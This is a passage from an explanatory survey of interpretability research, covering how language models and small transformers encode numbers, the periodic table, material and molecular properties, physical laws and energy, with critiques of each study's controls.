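The circles explain less for tasks beyond addition and subtraction. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix on several other tasks in GPT-J and compared its effect with that of the real hidden state.

| Task | Effect of the helix, as a share of the real state's effect |
|---|---|
| Subtracting 23 | 95% |
| Adding two numbers | 86% |
| Dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder | 83% |
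| Solving x − a = 0 | 68% |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 66% |

On division, multiplication and the equation, the helix did worse than an equal number of directions chosen only to capture the most variation in the hidden states of numbers. Those states therefore contain something useful for these tasks that the helix leaves out, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

No one seems to have published a comparable account of how a text-trained model encodes more advanced mathematics, such as functions, derivatives, groups or the statements of theorems. The nearest case for groups is addition with wrap-around, since the numbers 0 to 9 form a group under addition modulo 10. However, researchers have worked out how networks perform this operation in most detail by studying small transformers trained on nothing else, so their training data contained no definition of a group.

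Derivatives would be a reasonable next target because the right answer is easy to predict. If a model uses an encoded function to differentiate, changing that encoding from x² to x³ should change the answer from 2x to 3x² without changing answers about unrelated functions in the same prompt.

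## Chemical elements, molecules and materials

Atomic number rises by one from each chemical element to the next, while chemical behaviour repeats at intervals. Lithium, sodium and potassium, for example, are all soft metals that react with water. A language model could encode the first pattern as a line and the second as a circle, which together would form a helix like the one for whole numbers. *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) reports a spiral of this kind in Meta's Llama models. Studies of molecules and materials have focused less on shapes and more on whether a model encodes information that it can't express in its written answers.

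### The periodic table as a spiral

Lei and Cooper used the first 50 elements, from hydrogen to tin, because a smaller Llama model sometimes got facts about heavier elements wrong. They put each element into 11 unfinished sentences, such as "The atomic number of Al is", and 11 questions, such as "What is the atomic number of Al?". They saved the hidden state at the last token after every layer of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

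Chemists call a column of the periodic table a group and a row a period. There are 18 groups. The spiral uses the atomic number r as its height and turns the group g into an angle, θ = 360° × g/18, so that each element has the coordinates

(cos θ, sin θ, r)

Elements in the same group then lie directly above one another.

| Element | Atomic number | Group | Angle | Point on the spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
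| Beryllium | 4 | 2 | 40° | (0.77, 0.64, 4) |
| Magnesium | 12 | 2 | 40° | (0.77, 0.64, 12) |
| Carbon | 6 | 14 | 280° | (0.17, −0.98, 6) |
| Silicon | 14 | 14 | 280° | (0.17, −0.98, 14) |

A second version multiplies the first two coordinates by r, which makes the spiral widen as it rises.

The researchers tested these shapes in the 70B model, which has 80 layers. They reduced the hidden states after layer 20 to the 30 directions in which they vary most, and used regression to find a matrix W and a vector b that map the reduced states to points on the spiral. Each time, they left one element out. To predict its hidden state, they took the average state of the other 49 elements, h̄, and made the smallest change that would move it to the missing element's point f:

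ĥ = h̄ + W⁺(f − W h̄ − b)

Here W⁺, the pseudo-inverse of W, converts a shift on the spiral into a shift of the hidden state. They then ran the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element" and replaced the hidden state at "element" with this prediction. The prompt names no element, so the model can only get the element's identity from the replacement state.

With either spiral, more than 70 percent of the model's answers were within 2 of the correct atomic number. Random guesses between 1 and 50 would be that close about 10 percent of the time. An error of 2 is still large in chemistry, since it is the difference between neon, a nearly inert gas, and magnesium, a flammable metal.

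### Was the spiral fitted or found?

Lei and Cooper chose the spiral in advance, along with lines and flat spirals, and tested how well each shape worked. A regression with 30 weights per coordinate and only 49 elements can fit many shapes fairly well, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. The patches are better evidence because they did not use the target element's own hidden state, and they worked poorly when the researchers shuffled the atomic numbers or the angles. But leaving out one element is an easier test than leaving out a whole row of the periodic table.

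A spiral is also a less specific finding than it sounds, because any model that encodes atomic number along one direction and group around a circle will contain one.

For most of these elements, the spiral could follow from atomic number alone. For 39 of the 50, namely hydrogen and those from aluminium (13) onwards, the group is the remainder when the atomic number is divided by 18, with 18 in place of 0, so the angle is just the atomic number on a circle of period 18. Only the eleven from helium to magnesium are different. Carbon, for instance, has atomic number 6 but belongs to group 14. A model that placed ordinary numbers on a circle of period 18 could therefore pass most of the test without having learned any chemistry.

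Lei and Cooper checked for this with a prompt about Arabic numerals, and the same spiral worked notably worse for the numbers 1 to 50. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for numbers also has no circle of period 18, so the repetition probably comes from what the model has learned about elements. The eleven exceptions would make a sharper test, because the two explanations predict different angles for them.

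The model may still have learned something fairly simple about elements. The 2019 materials word embeddings also reflected the layout of the periodic table, so word co-occurrence may be enough to produce the spiral. The intervention tested only atomic numbers, so it shows that the model can use a position on the spiral to write a number, but not that it uses the angle to answer chemistry questions. Researchers could test that by changing only the angle and asking the model for the element's group.

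### From overlapping properties to separate answers

In the first layer of the 70B model, hidden states cluster by sentence template, regardless of the element. By the middle layers, the 11 sentences about each element form a tight cluster, and chemically similar elements lie near each other, even though the sentences prompt only for the atomic number.

Lei and Cooper then trained linear probes on every layer. Some treated group and period as quantities, and others treated them as categories. The probes for quantities were already accurate in the middle layers, sometimes more so than in the last layer. The probes for categories improved between the middle layers and the last, from an accuracy of about 0.7 to nearly 1.0 for period and from about 0.6 to nearly 1.0 for group. Most of their mistakes in the middle layers were near misses, such as predicting group 7 for an element in group 8. Broad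 categories such as metal and non-metal, however, were at least as clear in the middle layers as in the last.

The researchers conclude that middle layers encode continuous, overlapping properties and that later layers sharpen the boundaries. The sharpening may have little to do with chemistry. When the model is prompted for an element's group, the final matrix has to turn the last hidden state into a high score for "2" or "14", and that step is a linear classifier. If the model answers correctly, a probe on the last layer should do well too.

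Results from Llama 2 7B provide some support for this explanation. The model splits "12" into "1" and "2", so ten of the eighteen group numbers start with the same token. It can write that first digit without distinguishing those groups in its hidden states. Probes classified groups with accuracy below 0.4 in this model and above 0.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a single token for each group number. Probes that predicted the group as a quantity scored about the same in both models.

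In the preprint *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), Lei and Cooper applied the logit lens to the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is". The token "12" entered the top 50 only in late layers, although probes can recover atomic numbers much earlier. After a question, the next token is usually a word like "The" instead of the answer. Probes did worse on question prompts than on unfinished sentences, and the gap widened in the later layers, with a significant trend in 12 of 15 combinations of model and property. The middle layers are therefore the place to start when studying what a model encodes about magnesium.

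### Indirect recall

By indirect recall, Lei and Cooper mean that a model's hidden states encode a property that the prompt didn't ask for. They trained probes to predict one property, such as the group, from three kinds of hidden state:

- the last token of a sentence that asks for the group
- the last token of a sentence that asks for something else
- the element's name, before the sentence mentions any property

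About halfway through the network, the second kind gave better predictions than the third, so asking about one property seems to make others easier to recover. Beyond about 60 percent of the network's depth, sentences that ask for the group gave the best predictions and sentences that ask for something else gave the worst. Linear maps from the hidden states for one property to those for another also worked best in the middle layers, excluding the early layers, where similar wording inflates the scores.

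The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the hidden states come from different tokens as well as different prompts. "Recall" may also be too strong a word. The probes show that information about the group is available when the model is computing an atomic number, but no intervention tested whether the model uses it.

### Band gaps: when a probe beats the written answer

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, compared what 25 language models write about materials with what probes can recover from three of them. The models are now dated, with GPT-4.1 among the newest. In two of the four tasks, the models had to give a number for a material's band gap or dielectric constant from its chemical formula alone. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can move freely through a material, and it is zero in metals and large in insulators.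 The dielectric constant measures how much a material weakens an electric field inside it. A formula alone doesn't determine either property. For example, diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but diamond is an insulator and graphite conducts electricity.

The researchers tested the models before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). They then trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, in every layer of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows root mean square errors, so lower is better.

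| | Band gap | Dielectric constant |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds in the dataset | 38,644 | 4,870 |
| Best written answers before fine-tuning | 1.3 eV | 5.4 |
| Best written answers after fine-tuning | 0.70 eV | 1.8 |
| Probes compared with the same models' written answers | As good or better | About three times the error |

In all three models, probes on middle layers predicted band gaps at least as well as the written answers did. Venugopal and colleagues call this a "head bottleneck", meaning that the model encodes more about the band gap than it can express in text.

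Another possible explanation is that the probes were trained to minimise squared error, while the written answer was the most common of ten attempts. Suppose that, given a model's hidden states, a compound's band gap is equally likely to be 0 or 2 eV. A probe would predict 1 eV and always be off by 1 eV. A written answer of 0 would be right half the time and off by 2 eV the other half, for a root mean square error of 1.41 eV. The probe would have the lower error even though both used the same information. It would be fairer to compare the probes with the average of many written answers, weighted by probability.

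For the dielectric constant, by contrast, the model's written answers were more accurate than the probes. The smaller dataset doesn't seem to be the reason, because probes for band gaps still did well after the researchers cut that dataset to the same size. Most of the difference came from materials with unusually high values. For compounds within half a standard deviation of the average, the probes' error was 0.9 to 1.6 times that of the written answers, and it rose to 2.4 to 3.8 times when the range widened to three standard deviations. Because the probes use the model's state before it writes the first digit, they may miss something that the model computes as it writes.

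The models were fine-tuned on about 31,000 band gaps. Before that, their answers were poor, though often consistent across attempts. The probes therefore don't show how much the models had learned about band gaps from ordinary text.

Another task asked for facts from the materials literature, such as a property of barium titanate. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from between 2 and 6 percent to as much as 68 percent. The initial scores may understate what the models knew, since such questions have many reasonable answers and only a few were marked correct. After fine-tuning, the models did better on answers that had appeared often in the fine-tuning data, but the frequency of the material in the question made no difference. Venugopal and colleagues conclude that the models learned which terms go together without learning, for example, why a material is piezoelectric.

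### Molecules: when the written answer beats a probe

In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) found the reverse in Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B. They examined two properties that matter for drugs. LogP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid than in water, and the topological polar surface area (TPSA) estimates how much of its surface belongs to polar atoms such as oxygen and nitrogen.

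The researchers trained ridge regression probes on the model's hidden states for 1,000 molecules, taken at layer 24 of 36. They also asked the model to estimate the properties of 200 molecules. With molecules in the common SMILES notation, the rank correlation between the model's answers and the correct values was 0.62 for logP and 0.64 for TPSA. The probes did much worse than the written answers in all nine notations tested.

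The two studies probably disagree mainly because Raja and colleagues told the model to reason step by step. Software computes both properties by adding up contributions from parts of the molecule, so a model can do the same in writing. For the amino acid alanine, the standard TPSA contributions are 26.02 for the nitrogen with its two hydrogens, 17.07 for the double-bonded oxygen and 20.23 for the oxygen with a hydrogen, which gives 63.32. A hidden state computed before the model writes these steps need not contain the total. There is no comparable sum for band gaps, and the fine-tuned models had learned to give the number directly, so they had to do much of the computation before writing the first digit.

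The probes for band gaps had about 31,000 training examples, while those for molecules had at most 1,000, which is few for hidden states with 2,560 entries. The 200 molecules in the written test were also a separate selection, limited to fairly large molecules with at least two rings. A better experiment would use the same molecules for the probes and the written test, ask for answers with and without written steps, and probe the hidden states after each step. Neither result shows that text-trained models generally encode more or less than they can write, and neither study changed the encoded property to see whether the answer would change too.

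### One molecule in several notations

Chemists have several ways to write a molecule as text. In SMILES, alanine is CC(N)C(=O)O. The letters are atoms, parentheses mark side branches, "=" is a double bond, and most hydrogens are left out. Alanine's systematic name is (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid. InChI starts with the chemical formula, here C3H7NO2. CML and MolJSON list every atom and bond separately. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026) introduced MolJSON.

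These results are for Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched on. Hydrogen-bond donors are, roughly, the nitrogen and oxygen atoms that carry a hydrogen.

| Notation | Atoms of one element counted correctly | Hydrogen-bond donors counted correctly | Rank correlation, logP | Rank correlation, TPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | 74.0% | 30.0% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Systematic name | 71.0% | 58.5% | 0.71 | 0.40 |
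| InChI | 95.5% | 23.0% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| CML | 99.5% | 78.5% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| MolJSON | 80.0% | 52.0% | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Much of this variation comes from what each notation makes explicit. CML gives the number of hydrogens on each atom, which is almost all the model needs to count hydrogen-bond donors, whereas in SMILES the model has to infer the hydrogens. InChI includes a formula that gives the atom counts. A correct count in one notation is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes the molecule's structure.

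The notation also affects the hidden states, which clustered by notation when Raja and colleagues plotted them for several models. A concept, as defined earlier, should be identifiable across contexts, and by that standard these models lack a single, shared concept of a molecule. The probes on Qwen3-4B worked best with MolJSON, which didn't exist when the model was trained. But when the same model wrote its estimates of TPSA, MolJSON gave the lowest rank correlation of all nine notations.

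Extra training on chemistry can make a model more dependent on one notation. ChemDFM-v2.0 is Qwen2.5-14B trained further on chemical literature and molecules. It matched descriptions to SMILES strings correctly 67 percent of the time, up from 17 percent for the original model, but its accuracy at counting atoms in InChI strings fell from 90 to 28 percent. A related model trained to reason kept almost all of the gain on SMILES and still counted atoms in InChI well.

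Even a transformer trained only on SMILES strings is sensitive to how a molecule is written. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to MolFormer, one such model. Features in early layers track positions in the string, and those in later layers respond to atoms within particular chemical groups. A molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, and software picks one as the standard form. Switching to another valid string for the same molecule changed MolFormer's hidden states more than making the string invalid did.

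### Element vectors from text and from crystals

Rignanese (2026), in *How many dimensions does chemical identity need?*, compared fifteen published sets of element vectors. Three were learned from scientific text, and the others came from tables of properties or from models trained on crystal structures. Rignanese reduced each set to its four or eight main dimensions and used them to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The test compounds contained combinations of elements that were absent from training.

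The table gives some of the results from a linear model for 86 elements. The last column is the average share of an element's five nearest neighbours that are in the same chemical family, such as the halogens.

| Element vectors | Error with 4 dimensions (meV per atom) | Error with 8 dimensions | Neighbours in the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat2vec (the 2019 word embeddings) | 216 | 153 | 65% |
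| MatScholar (text) | 216 | 151 | 65% |
| MatSciBERT (a transformer trained on text) | 287 | 217 | 38% |
| Chemeleon (crystal structures) | 209 | 166 | 52% |
| CGNF (crystal structures) | 148 | 110 | 74% |
| Position in the periodic table | 192 | 143 (7 dimensions) | 77% |
| Random | 345 | 287 | 20% |
| Learned for this task | 84 | 64 | 72% |

The text-based vectors contain chemical information, since all three beat random ones and mat2vec groups elements into families fairly well. As a group, though, they did worst at predicting energies, partly because their main dimensions reflect things other than energy. The top four dimensions of mat2vec capture 36 percent of the space that Rignanese's model learned for this task, and the top eight capture 59 percent. Papers mention elements together for many reasons, including shared applications, so it makes sense that the directions relevant to energy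 aren't always the largest. Predicting formation energy also favours vectors learned from crystals, and a test about applications might favour the text-based ones.

The transformer's poor result should be read with particular caution, because a single fixed vector may leave out most of what the model encodes in context. Gilligan, Cobelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Sampling Latent Material-Property Information From LLM-Derived Embedding Representations* that vectors from language models can reflect material properties, but only with the right contextual cues.

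The row for position in the periodic table shows that position groups elements into families better than any of the published vectors but predicts energies less well than many of them. The four dimensions Rignanese found most useful include a scale of electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons), atomic size and the filling of one electron shell. The Llama spiral's coordinates are only atomic number and group, so a model could encode the spiral perfectly and still lack much of what determines how elements combine.

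## Physical laws in models trained on text

The chemistry studies mostly looked for properties of single elements, molecules or materials. To test for a physical law, researchers have to change one property and see how another changes. Studies of text-trained models have started to do this, though the best-controlled one checks only whether a relationship has the right direction.

### Grain size as an example

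Most metals consist of small crystals called grains. They bend permanently when dislocations, which are line-shaped defects, move through the grains. *A phase field model of coupled crack and dislocations* (2026) attributes the classical relation between strength and grain size to dislocations piling up at the boundaries between grains, which concentrates the stress there. Larger grains have room for longer pile-ups and so give way under a smaller load. The relation is called the Hall–Petch law:

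σ = σ₀ + k/√d

Here σ is the yield strength (the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently), d is the average grain size, and σ₀ and k are material constants. For copper, *Deep learning driven framework for optimization of polycrystalline microstructures* (2026) uses σ₀ = 25 MPa and k = 0.11 MPa√m. Grains of 4 micrometres then give a yield strength of 80 MPa, and grains of 1 micrometre give 135 MPa.

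Strength therefore depends inversely on grain size. Other properties depend on it directly. For example, hot metal slowly stretches under a constant load, which is called creep, and larger grains resist it better when diffusion is the cause. Density hardly depends on grain size. These properties only illustrate the kinds of law in the experiment below.

### Reading mechanisms as words

In *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, Buehler (2026) asked whether Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it represents the physics behind its answers to materials questions. The model is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters according to *LibreGemma4e4b*, LibreYOLO's unmodified copy of its weights.

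Buehler first turned hidden states from 50 held-out descriptions of materials into ranked lists of words. One readout used the model's vocabulary directly, and the other used the Jacobian lens, which also estimates how later layers would transform the hidden state. Three independently fitted Jacobian lenses gave reproducible rankings of the concepts. In a blinded test, lists of words without the target terms were enough to identify 9 of 10 families of mechanisms.

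This is good evidence that the hidden states encode what kind of process a description is about, but much weaker evidence that they encode a physical law. The 2019 materials embeddings placed battery cathodes near one another using only word statistics, and a description of grain boundaries could bring up words about strengthening in the same way. "Strength", "grain" and "boundary" might top the list whether the model encodes smaller grains as making copper stronger or weaker.

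### An order that came from the numbers

In a second experiment, with 72 prompts, Buehler compared the positions of the hidden states without using any answer options. States for the same mechanism lay near each other, but numerical comparison explained the graph of neighbouring states as well as physical organisation did.

It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose every question about strength gives the grain sizes of two metals and asks which is stronger, while every question about creep asks which resists it better. The right answer is always the smaller number in the first set and the larger number in the second. Hidden states that encode only "choose the smaller number" or "choose the larger number" would then separate the two mechanisms perfectly. (These questions are invented, but they have the same weakness.)

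A probe trained on such prompts could score well even on held-out questions, since the numbers in those questions would follow the same pattern. Comparing the model with an untrained network wouldn't reveal the problem either, because models learn to compare numbers during training.

### Reversing only the physical input

To solve this, Buehler used pairs of prompts that differed only in the direction of the physical input. In the grain-size example, the grains would grow in one prompt and shrink in the other. The comparison is meant to show how the hidden state changes between the two prompts and whether that change follows the law.

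The experiment covered 60 relations, fixed in advance, of which 40 were directional (direct or inverse) and 20 were physically neutral. The movements put direct, neutral and inverse laws in the right order, and they had the correct orientation for 39 of the 40 directional laws, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. Controls based on wording did little better than chance.

A simplified model of a hidden state shows why the movement can reveal a law that the states themselves obscure. Let s be +1 if the grains grow and −1 if they shrink, and let L be +1 for a direct law, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an inverse one. The correct outcome is then s × L. Suppose the hidden state is

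h = b + s·c + s·L·o

where b contains everything the two versions share, such as the topic, c is the direction that encodes growing or shrinking, and o is the direction that encodes the outcome. Subtracting the state for shrinking grains from the state for growing grains gives

Δh = 2c + 2L·o

The shared part b has disappeared. With invented values of c = (2, 0) and o = (0, 1), and a different b for each property, the states could be:

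| Property | Law | Grains grow | Grains shrink | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep resistance | Direct | (2, −1) | (−2, −3) | (4, 2) |
| Density | Neutral | (2, 0.5) | (−2, 0.5) | (4, 0) |
| Yield strength | Inverse | (2, 2) | (−2, 4) | (4, −2) |

The first entry of each state shows only whether the grains grow. The second depends more on the topic than on the outcome. When the grains grow, it is 2 if strength falls and −1 if creep resistance rises, so ranking the outcomes by this entry in single states would put them in the wrong order. In the movements, the second entry is 2, 0 and −2, as the laws require.

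The result also rules out a model in which the words for the input and the words for the law each add a fixed vector to the hidden state and nothing combines them. In such a model, reversing the input would produce the same movement, 2c, for every law. The correct movement depends on the product s × L, so some nonlinear part of the network must have combined the input and the law. Word co-occurrence leaves out this kind of information.

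However, a law's orientation is only a small part of it. *A phase field model of coupled crack and dislocations* notes growing evidence that in very small grains, strength depends on 1/d instead of 1/√d, where d is the grain size. Reducing the grain size to a quarter would multiply the grain-size term by four under the first formula and by two under the second. Both are inverse laws, so a test of orientation can't show which one a model encodes, or whether it encodes any formula.

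The movement also followed a law that Buehler had supplied in the prompt. A model can apply "strength falls as grain size rises" to a question without having learned any metallurgy. Testing a false law as well, such as that copper gets stronger as its grains grow, would show whether the model was following the prompt or what it had learned in training.

### From the law to the answer

Buehler also pushed selected representations in the model's hidden states in opposite directions. In all 12 matched cases, this made the physically appropriate answer more or less likely, as intended. Some of what the model encodes therefore affects how likely it is to give a particular answer to an engineering question, though the effect may be too small to change the answer.

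Further interventions patched in states from counterfactual prompts, in which the physics pointed to the opposite answer. These patches transferred opposing decision signals between mechanisms and between answer formats. The transfer between formats makes it less likely that the patches only made the model write "A" instead of "B", because such a patch shouldn't work when the answers take another form.

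The transfer between mechanisms is harder to interpret. If a state from a question about grain size can influence an answer about corrosion, the information it carries can't be specific to grain size. It may be something general, such as "the property increases" or "choose the first material". Gemma could compute the consequence of each law separately and then pass it to a shared part of the network that selects the answer. Llama-3.1-8B similarly uses one adder for months, weekdays and plain numbers.

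The movements depend on the law, but measuring them does not show that the model uses the law to answer. Patching does change the answer, but the patches seem to carry a general decision. To test whether the model uses the law, researchers could copy only the part of the state that encodes it from a prompt with an inverse law to one with a direct law. If the model uses that part, its answer should reverse while it still encodes that the grains are growing.

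Results from one small model show that a text-trained transformer can encode the direction of a physical relationship in this way. Larger models may not do the same, and Gemma may behave differently with laws outside the 60. Finding where the ability comes from would require comparing checkpoints or training data.

### Irrelevant numbers in physics problems

An ordinary physics problem doesn't state which law applies, so the model has to choose one and work out which quantities it needs. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested how well models ignore irrelevant quantities. In one problem, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m². Its kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 J whatever the floor area. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this answer for floor areas of 10, 20, 40 and 80 m², but the probability it assigned to the answer was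 2.8 times as high at 10 m² as at 80 m².

The researchers built 155 problems with four versions each. For most, a computer algebra system proved that the changed detail doesn't appear in the formula for the answer. In the others, the versions expressed the same quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW, and an exact conversion showed that they were equivalent. The measure of sensitivity was the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer:

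S = max over j of [log p(answer | first version) − log p(answer | version j)]

A problem counted as sensitive if S was at least 0.5, meaning that the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. By this standard, half of the 140 problems in the main test were sensitive for Qwen.

| What changes between versions | Problems | Sensitive | Average S |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant quantity, such as floor area | 35 | 34% | 0.5 |
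| An irrelevant quantity with the same units as the answer | 100 | 53% | 1.3 |
| The units of a relevant quantity | 5 | 100% | 9.0 |

The second row is more informative than the last, which covers only five problems. The last row's seemingly alarming result may only mean that the model prefers to answer in the units that the question uses. In the second row, the effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one torque problem, where the correct answer was 6.928 N·m and a separate system had a torque of 6.9 N·m, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

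A model that used only the relevant law and its inputs would have an S of zero. Qwen may well compute the right law while another process favours numbers already in the prompt. That would explain how it can be correct every time and still lose confidence. Buehler found the same danger in the 72-prompt experiment, where comparing numbers could be mistaken for using physics.

A linear probe could partly predict this sensitivity before the model began to answer. It used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after layer 18 of 28, averaged over the four versions. Given one sensitive problem and one stable one, the probe ranked them correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 73 percent, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish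 this score from the probe's. The probe may therefore be detecting general uncertainty instead of anything specific to physics.

Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads in layer 16 on 20 problems where Qwen was especially sensitive to an irrelevant number with the right units. They measured the change in S as a share of its original value, so a score of 1 means the fall in confidence has disappeared. Disabling the heads scored 1.87, while random changes of the same size averaged 0.02. A score above 1 means the effect has reversed. If an irrelevant number had lowered the log-probability by 2, for example, it would now raise it by 1.74. The heads clearly affect how the irrelevant number influences the answer, but disabling them doesn't remove that influence.

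Findings from one model need checking in another, because sensitivity can differ widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sensitive on only 23 percent of the same problems, less than half Qwen's rate. However, the difficulty is partly common to both models. Of Llama's 32 sensitive problems, 25 were also sensitive for Qwen, compared with an expected 16 if the two were unrelated.

### Energy in trajectories written as text

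A language model can also continue a series of measurements without any accompanying words. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, used this ability to look for the concept of energy in Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 was trained on text and saw the simulated trajectories only in its prompts.

The researchers simulated two systems. In the first, two springs connect three masses along a line. Each mass has a position and a velocity, so the system has six quantities. In the second, three pendulums hang side by side, connected by springs, and swing in three dimensions. This system has 18 quantities, and its motion is chaotic. The total energy of each system is the kinetic energy of the masses (½mv² each) plus the potential energy of the springs. For the pendulums, it also includes gravitational potential energy, which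 depends on their height.

The researchers rescaled each series, removed the decimal points and wrote it as text, such as "-1348, -740, -54, 582, 1050". Qwen3 tokenizes each digit separately. Each prompt contained 64 to 1,024 past values from one series, with no instructions, and the model had to continue the series for 32 steps. The forecasts generally improved with more history, though the pendulums remained harder to predict.

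Song and colleagues then trained 85 sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features each, one for each combination of 17 layers and five history lengths. They correlated every feature's activation with the system's total, kinetic and potential energy, and compared the 100 strongest correlations with those for random values. The correlations with energy were consistently stronger. For the springs, they grew with history length. For the pendulums, the correlations with kinetic energy first fell and then rose at very long histories, which the researchers attribute to potential energy making up most of the total. In both systems, the correlations with total energy were weak in the lowest layers, rose steeply towards the middle and then levelled off or fell slightly.

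### Could something simpler explain the correlation?

The prompts don't contain enough information to determine the energy. If every mass were ten times heavier and every spring ten times stiffer, the masses would move in exactly the same way and the prompts would be identical, but the system would have ten times the energy. Rescaling also removes differences in amplitude, so doubling all the movements in the spring system quadruples its energy without changing any of the rescaled series. A feature can therefore correlate with energy only through something else in the text that tends to vary with energy.

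A feature could correlate with energy because it tracks the size of the current number. A mass's kinetic energy depends on the square of its velocity, so a feature that responds to extreme values in a velocity series will correlate with kinetic energy. For the pendulums, a feature that tracks the numbers in a height series will correlate with potential energy. A feature that tracks frequency could also correlate with energy, since stiffer springs vibrate faster and store more energy when stretched by the same amount. Amplitude in physical units is an unlikely explanation, because rescaling removes it.

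The researchers tried to rule out coincidental matches by checking whether the features most correlated with total energy also correlated with kinetic and potential energy. But total energy is the sum of the two, so for any feature activation f,

cov(f, total) = cov(f, kinetic) + cov(f, potential)

A feature that varies with the total must vary with at least one of the total's parts, whatever the feature represents. Random values are not part of the total, so they are an easy baseline to beat on this check.

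The choice of random baseline matters for total energy too. Without friction, total energy stays constant throughout a simulation, so a longer history adds tokens but no new energy values. Random values drawn separately at each step would become less correlated with any feature as the history grew, and the baseline did fall this way for the springs. Shuffling the energies among whole simulations would be a fairer control.

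Nor does a good forecast require energy. The position x of a single mass on a spring, measured at regular intervals, follows the rule

x(next) = 2 cos(θ) × x(now) − x(before)

where θ is the angle by which the oscillation advances in one step. When θ is 60 degrees, the rule is just to subtract the previous value from the current one, as in 0, 87, 87, 0, −87, −87. The system of three masses obeys a longer rule of the same type, based on the last six values. A model that had worked out the coefficients from the history could continue the series without representing mass, force or energy. More history would also help it to estimate them, so the improvement with context fits this explanation as well.

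Song and colleagues intervened on the four layers with the highest average correlation, setting the 1 percent of features most correlated with energy, about 100 per layer, to zero. Forecasts for the springs became substantially worse at all three history lengths tested, from 256 to 1,024. Forecasts for the pendulums suffered more with longer histories, where the correlations were also more convincing. But they report no comparison with removing the same number of random features, and removing 100 active features from each of four layers could easily harm a forecast even if none of them represented energy.

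The researchers also analysed Qwen3-14B, comparing energy with simpler quantities, including a mass's displacement, its velocity and the squares of both. They used gradients to estimate which entries of the hidden state matter most for the predicted digits, and checked whether these are the entries that correlate with each quantity. This comparison is better designed because it treats the simpler quantities as alternatives to energy. But a gradient estimates the effect of a very small change, and an entry can affect the predicted digits for reasons unrelated to the quantity it correlates with.

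A direct test would change the encoded energy by a known amount and compare the model's new forecast with the one calculated from physics. If the model uses kinetic energy, doubling the encoded value for a mass without changing its position should make the forecast speed 1.41 times as high.

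## Oscillators and planetary orbits in models trained on simulated motion

Some researchers train transformers only on simulated motion, such as the positions of a mass on a spring. The training data doesn't contain the word "force" or the formula F = ma, so whatever these models encode about physics comes from the numbers. In the Qwen3 experiments on energy, by contrast, some of the physics could have come from the model's training text.

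Simulated motion is a good test because, unlike most text, it follows known equations. Researchers can therefore compute the true value of any quantity at any moment, list the methods that would give the right prediction, and work out how the model's output should change when they alter a quantity it encodes.

### Looking for one hidden number

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) studied how a transformer predicts the motion of a mass on a spring. They developed their tests on an easier problem. Each training sequence consists of pairs of numbers (x, y) with y = wx, where w is fixed within a sequence but differs between sequences. After some pairs, the model gets a new x and has to predict y. For example, if the pairs are (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.3, −0.12), then w is 0.4, and the answer for x = 0.25 is 0.1. The acceleration of a frictionless mass on a spring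 has the same form, since it is a constant times the mass's position.

The number w is an intermediate, meaning a quantity that the model uses in its computation but that is neither an input nor an output. In general,

Y = g(X, I)

where X is the input, Y the output, g the method and I the method's intermediate. A model that uses the method should have I somewhere in its hidden states.

But I may be there in an unexpected form, such as w² instead of w. To allow for this, the researchers invented the Taylor probe. Instead of matching I itself, as a linear probe does, it matches some polynomial in I:

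a₁I + a₂I² + … + aₙIⁿ ≈ u · h

It fits the coefficients a and the weights u together to maximize the correlation between the two sides. A model can also predict y without computing w. Given only the pair (0.5, 0.2) and x = 0.25, it can halve the old y to get 0.1, because the new x is half the old one.

The 25 trained transformers had one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 entries. The smaller models often didn't encode w at all. Most of the larger ones encoded it linearly and a few encoded its square, while higher powers added almost nothing. Models that encoded w better generally made better predictions.

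A probe might still be reading w from a small part of the hidden state that the model doesn't use. The researchers also used a reverse probe, which predicts the whole hidden state from w and w². If it explains most of the variation in the hidden state, then the hidden state mostly encodes w. They also used the reverse probe to intervene on the model. They gave the probe w = 0.5, put the resulting hidden state into the model, and checked whether the model's output was now y = 0.5x for every sequence.

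This worked fully in 4 of the 25 models, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. In models that encoded w², the answers fitted both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square. The 16 failures suggest that it could also fail in harder cases, since this problem has a single unknown number and the researchers knew exactly what to look for.

From this trial, Kantamneni and colleagues derived four criteria for deciding whether a model uses a method:

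1. The hidden states encode the method's intermediate.
2. Models that encode the intermediate better make better predictions.
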